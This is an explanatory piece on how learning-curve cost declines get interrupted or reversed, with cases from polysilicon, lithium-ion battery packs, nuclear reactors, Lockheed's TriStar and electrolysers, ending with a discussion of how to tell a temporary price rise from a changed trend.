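A shortage of polysilicon interrupted the decline in solar module prices in the 2000s. Solar manufacturers had outgrown the supply from plants built mainly for the chip industry, and new plants took years to build. Polysilicon sold for around $30 a kilogram in 2003 and for more than $400 on the spot market in 2008. Modules used roughly 10 grams per watt, so a manufacturer buying at the spot price would have paid about $4 a watt for silicon, as much as finished modules sold for. Most manufacturers paid far less under long-term contracts, but module prices still stopped falling for about four years, while production grew rapidly. Once the new plants opened, silicon prices collapsed, and by 2011 module prices had more than halved.

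The fall in lithium-ion battery prices had a similar interruption in 2022. The average pack price rose by 7% to $151 a kilowatt-hour, the first increase since BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. The cause was more expensive materials and components rather than a lack of new production, since battery demand almost doubled that year. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, whose materials include a large share of lithium carbonate, cost 27% more than in 2021.

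By then, cells made up close to 83% of the cost of an electric car's battery pack, up from the traditional 70%. Pack makers had cut the cost of everything around the cell, so the pack's price depended more on the cost of materials. The price fell by 14% in 2023, to a record low of $139 per kWh. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Hit Record Low of $139/kWh* (2023) attributes the fall to cheaper materials, new factories and weaker demand than the industry had expected.

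The second increase came in 2026. BloombergNEF's latest survey, published on 1 December, found that battery pack prices had risen 5% to US$117 per kWh (Joule Post, *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh*, 2026). The 5% is after inflation (陆, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, 2026). The 2025 average of $108 is about $111 in 2026 money.

| Packs | Price per kilowatt-hour, 2026 | Change from 2025 |
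|---|---|---|
| All uses, worldwide | $117 | +5% |
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| Electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| All uses, China | $88 | +2% |
| All uses, Europe | $130 | -4% |
| All uses, North America | $145 | +16% |

Storage developers, especially in China, ordered more batteries than manufacturers had expected, and LFP cells ran short while material costs were rising. In North America, tariffs and the cost of local production pushed prices up. European buyers paid less because suppliers were competing for their orders and cheap Chinese batteries were still available.

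The 23% rise for storage followed a 45% fall that BloombergNEF reported in 2025, when Chinese manufacturers had too much capacity and were undercutting each other. Together, the two changes leave the price 32% below its 2024 level, a decline of 18% a year, which is slightly faster than the long-run average for all packs. Much of the 2026 increase may therefore have reversed an unusually deep price cut, with little change in the underlying cost.

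### Reactors built on site

Nuclear power has had the longest reversals. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering et al., 2016) estimates that the cost per kilowatt of US reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 nearly tripled over that period. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction and so understate the effect of delays.

Stricter safety rules, the usual explanation, account for only part of the increase in nuclear construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) applied an engineering cost model to American plants and attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to supervision of workers and other "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware. Later plants of a given design also tended to cost more than the first. Reactor builders had to organise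 a new workforce on a new site, whereas a factory can repeat the same operation thousands of times in one place.

Reactor construction costs also rose in France, even though one state-owned utility ordered reactors in long standard series. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) estimated that the real cost per kilowatt had more than tripled between the earliest and latest reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) found a much smaller increase using construction costs that France's national audit office published in 2012. The utility had moved to larger designs that cost more per kilowatt, but among reactors of the same size and type, costs fell as it built more.

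The French programme also shows that large units limit learning, because few of each design are built. It consisted of 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts, 20 of 1,300 and 4 of 1,450. Going from one reactor to four of the same design is only two doublings. Even if each doubling cuts costs by 10%, switching to a new design that costs 25% more cancels the savings.

South Korea also built its reactors in series, and changed its designs and suppliers less. Lovering and colleagues found that its construction cost per kilowatt fell by about half between the reactors begun in the early 1970s and those begun in 2008. Critics replied that the Korean figures came from the industry and hadn't been independently audited. If the figures are right, nuclear power doesn't inevitably get more expensive with experience, and the cost increases elsewhere had more to do with how those countries built their reactors.

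### Forgetting

Wright's law treats experience as permanent, but Lockheed seems to have lost a good deal of it while building the TriStar airliner. Deliveries fell from about 40 a year in the mid-1970s to fewer than ten in 1978, and the labour in each aircraft rose. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, explained this with a stock of experience that shrinks every month unless new production tops it up:

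E(next month) = 0.96 E(this month) + aircraft built this month

At that rate, only 61% of the experience at the start of a year remains at the end of it.

With steady production, the stock of experience, E, levels off at 25 months' output, when the 4% lost each month equals the month's production. For a factory making 40 aircraft a year, that is about 83 aircraft. If output then fell to eight a year, the stock would decline towards 17. At an illustrative learning rate of 20%, labour per aircraft would end up 68% higher than before the fall in output, even though cumulative production had kept rising.

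Forgetting is easy to miss until an industry stops growing. While production grows exponentially, the remaining experience is a constant fraction of cumulative production, so each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage as it would without forgetting.

Forgetting also resembles a loss of economies of scale, since both raise unit cost after output drops. Lockheed's case is more complicated still, because the company introduced a shorter TriStar late in the programme, and Benkard found that experience with the original version only partly carried over. The rate of forgetting probably varies a lot between factories, since Ford's wartime production of armoured cars showed no sign of forgetting.

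### Experience split between designs and countries

In a divided industry, a forecast can depend more on whose production is counted than on the learning rate. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) tested this with electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial kinds are alkaline electrolysers, which use fairly cheap materials such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which need platinum and iridium.

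Atouife and Jenkins first modelled the stack, the part that splits the water. They assumed a learning rate of 20%, with 15% and 25% as alternatives, and varied who learns from whom. In one version, every manufacturer learns from all production. In another, alkaline and PEM makers learn separately. In a third, Western and Chinese makers of each kind also learn separately.

If experience is shared across all electrolyser types, PEM stacks start with about 24 gigawatts of it, almost all from alkaline machines in the chlorine industry. If only PEM experience counts, they start with about 1 gigawatt. In either case, cumulative experience must reach 8.6 times its starting level to halve the cost, which is about 9 gigawatts from the smaller base and more than 200 from the larger one.

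| Target for Western PEM stacks, starting from $600 a kilowatt | Spending needed if all experience is shared | Spending needed if PEM makers learn separately |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | About $60 billion | About $3 billion |
| $100 | More than $890 billion | About $41 billion |

When countries or designs learn separately, each has to pay for its own progress. Atouife and Jenkins conclude that reaching a given cost everywhere then takes much more total investment, so dividing an industry doesn't necessarily make its products cheaper.

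Part of the gap in the table also comes from using a 20% learning rate in every version. Rates estimated from past costs would differ between versions. Suppose PEM capacity had doubled four times while total electrolyser capacity doubled once, and PEM stacks had become 20% cheaper. The learning rate would be 20% measured against total capacity but about 5% measured against PEM capacity. Counting only PEM capacity would therefore give more frequent doublings, with a smaller cost reduction at each one.

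Stacks account for less than half the cost of a hydrogen project. Atouife and Jenkins assigned a learning rate of 10% to the rest, which includes auxiliary equipment, engineering and construction. To get these costs down to $1,000 a kilowatt, American builders would need about 54 gigawatts of domestic projects if they learned only from their own work, or 189 gigawatts of projects worldwide if builders everywhere learned from one another. The study's deployment forecast for 2030 is 10 gigawatts in the United States and 98 worldwide, about a fifth of the domestic requirement and half of the global one.

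Together, these choices change the projected cost of American hydrogen by up to about $0.75 a kilogram, compared with a total cost of only around $1 a kilogram for hydrogen made from natural gas in the US. The study's deployment scenarios are deliberately simple, so the size of the gap is more informative than any single projected cost.

Battery prices are diverging between regions. Packs cost 11% more in the United States than in China in 2023. The premium for North America was 44% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Tariffs can produce such a gap even when factories everywhere are learning at the same pace, so the gap is poor evidence that regions are learning separately.

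### Separate curves and cost floors

When a trend line bends, forecasters usually forecast each component separately and add up the results. Suppose a hydrogen project costs $2,000 a kilowatt, with $600 for the stack and $1,400 for everything else. Using the two learning rates above, five doublings bring the total to about $1,020. Applying the stack's 20% rate to the whole project would give $655.

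Component curves need more data, and each extra exponent raises the risk of fitting random shocks. They also assume that the product will keep the same components. *Learning only buys you so much* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) gave the materials in nickel-based batteries their own slower curve and projected a pack price of about $124 a kilowatt-hour in 2030. The average price for all packs had already fallen to $108 by 2025. Nickel-based packs still cost $128, but buyers had been switching to LFP packs, which cost $81. Nickel and cobalt did limit the savings, as the paper projected, but manufacturers could largely avoid both metals.

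Many energy modellers set a cost floor to stop a formula from forecasting costs near zero, but most of the floors that Way and colleagues collected for solar power turned out to be too high. Modellers tend to base a floor on the current design, which engineers then change. For example, Kavlak and colleagues found that using less silicon per watt produced a large saving in module costs, so a floor based on the earlier design would have been too high even with a correct forecast of the silicon price.

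The coal study has a better-founded cost floor, because every coal plant has to burn coal and the study draws on more than a century of coal prices. A modeller can give such a floor a range of possible values instead of one fixed number.

### A temporary rise or a changed trend

A break test compares the average yearly change in cost before and after a suspected turning point. Based on BloombergNEF's figures, battery pack prices fell by about 19% a year from 2010 to 2020, but by only 6.5% a year from 2020 to 2026. If the yearly changes varied as much in the earlier period as in the later one, the difference between the two rates is about two and a half standard errors, which analysts would normally call significant.

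That result is weaker than it looks. If shocks persist as strongly as Farmer and Lafond's preferred estimate implies, the gap shrinks to less than two standard errors. Choosing 2020 after seeing the data also makes a false positive more likely. Costs can fall more slowly each year without breaking Wright's law, so a test of that law has to compare the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production.

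A slowdown in the fall of a technology's cost can take decades to detect. Suppose the yearly fall in the log cost of solar modules halved from 0.121 to 0.06. If shocks were independent and as large as in the past, the cost would take about 25 years to drift two standard deviations from the old trend. If the cost stopped falling altogether, it would take six years. Persistent shocks would roughly double both periods.

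The cause of a price rise can help show early whether it will last. A shortage is likely to pass if high prices are paying for new mines or factories. Taxes and tariffs may stay, but each raises the price once and leaves the later rate of decline unchanged. China cut its export tax rebate on batteries from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will abolish it in January 2027. Losing the whole rebate costs foreign buyers roughly 9%, which is less than a year's decline at the long-run rate. If cells are still storing more energy per kilogram of material and factories are wasting less, a slowdown in technical progress probably isn't the cause of a price rise. At American coal plants, by contrast, efficiency had stopped improving, which was a reason to expect a lasting change.

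Even people close to the market misjudge these signs. At the start of 2026, lithium prices were more than double their level a year earlier, though still about 70% below their 2022 peak, according to the IEA. In June, *Rising lithium battery material prices trigger widespread inflation* (Huang, 2026) described a "profound structural shift" in China's battery supply chains. By August, lithium carbonate was heading for about 140,000 yuan a tonne, down 10% in a month, and one consultancy was forecasting a slight surplus by 2027 (Das, 2026, *Lithium carbonate prices fall 10.3%, energy storage cells extend decline*). In December, an executive at Envision, a Chinese storage manufacturer, told 陆 that the price had dropped from a high of about 210,000 yuan to around 80,000.

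BloombergNEF's forecasts show how much the latest price can influence an expert. The figures are in different years' money, so small differences between them mean little.

| Survey | Forecast pack price | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $101 in 2023 | $139 |
| 2021 | Below $100 in 2024 | $115 |
| 2022 | $152 in 2023 | $139 |
| 2023 | $133 in 2024 | $115 |
| 2025 | $105 in 2026 | $117 |

The 2020 and 2021 forecasts of battery prices followed a decade of steep decline and were too low. After prices rose in 2022, BloombergNEF expected them to stay high for another year, but they fell. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reports the forecast for 2026, which again assumed that a recent fall would continue.

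BloombergNEF now expects pack prices to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its battery supply chain research, told Kothari in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that prices had peaked in early 2026 and were already coming down. She expects more gradual declines than in the past, and thinks policy and shortages typically can't change the direction of prices over five or ten years. Battery prices since 2010 support her view, but they include only one earlier increase. In 1975, rising construction costs for coal plants could also have looked like a passing effect of the oil crisis, but they kept rising for another 15 years.
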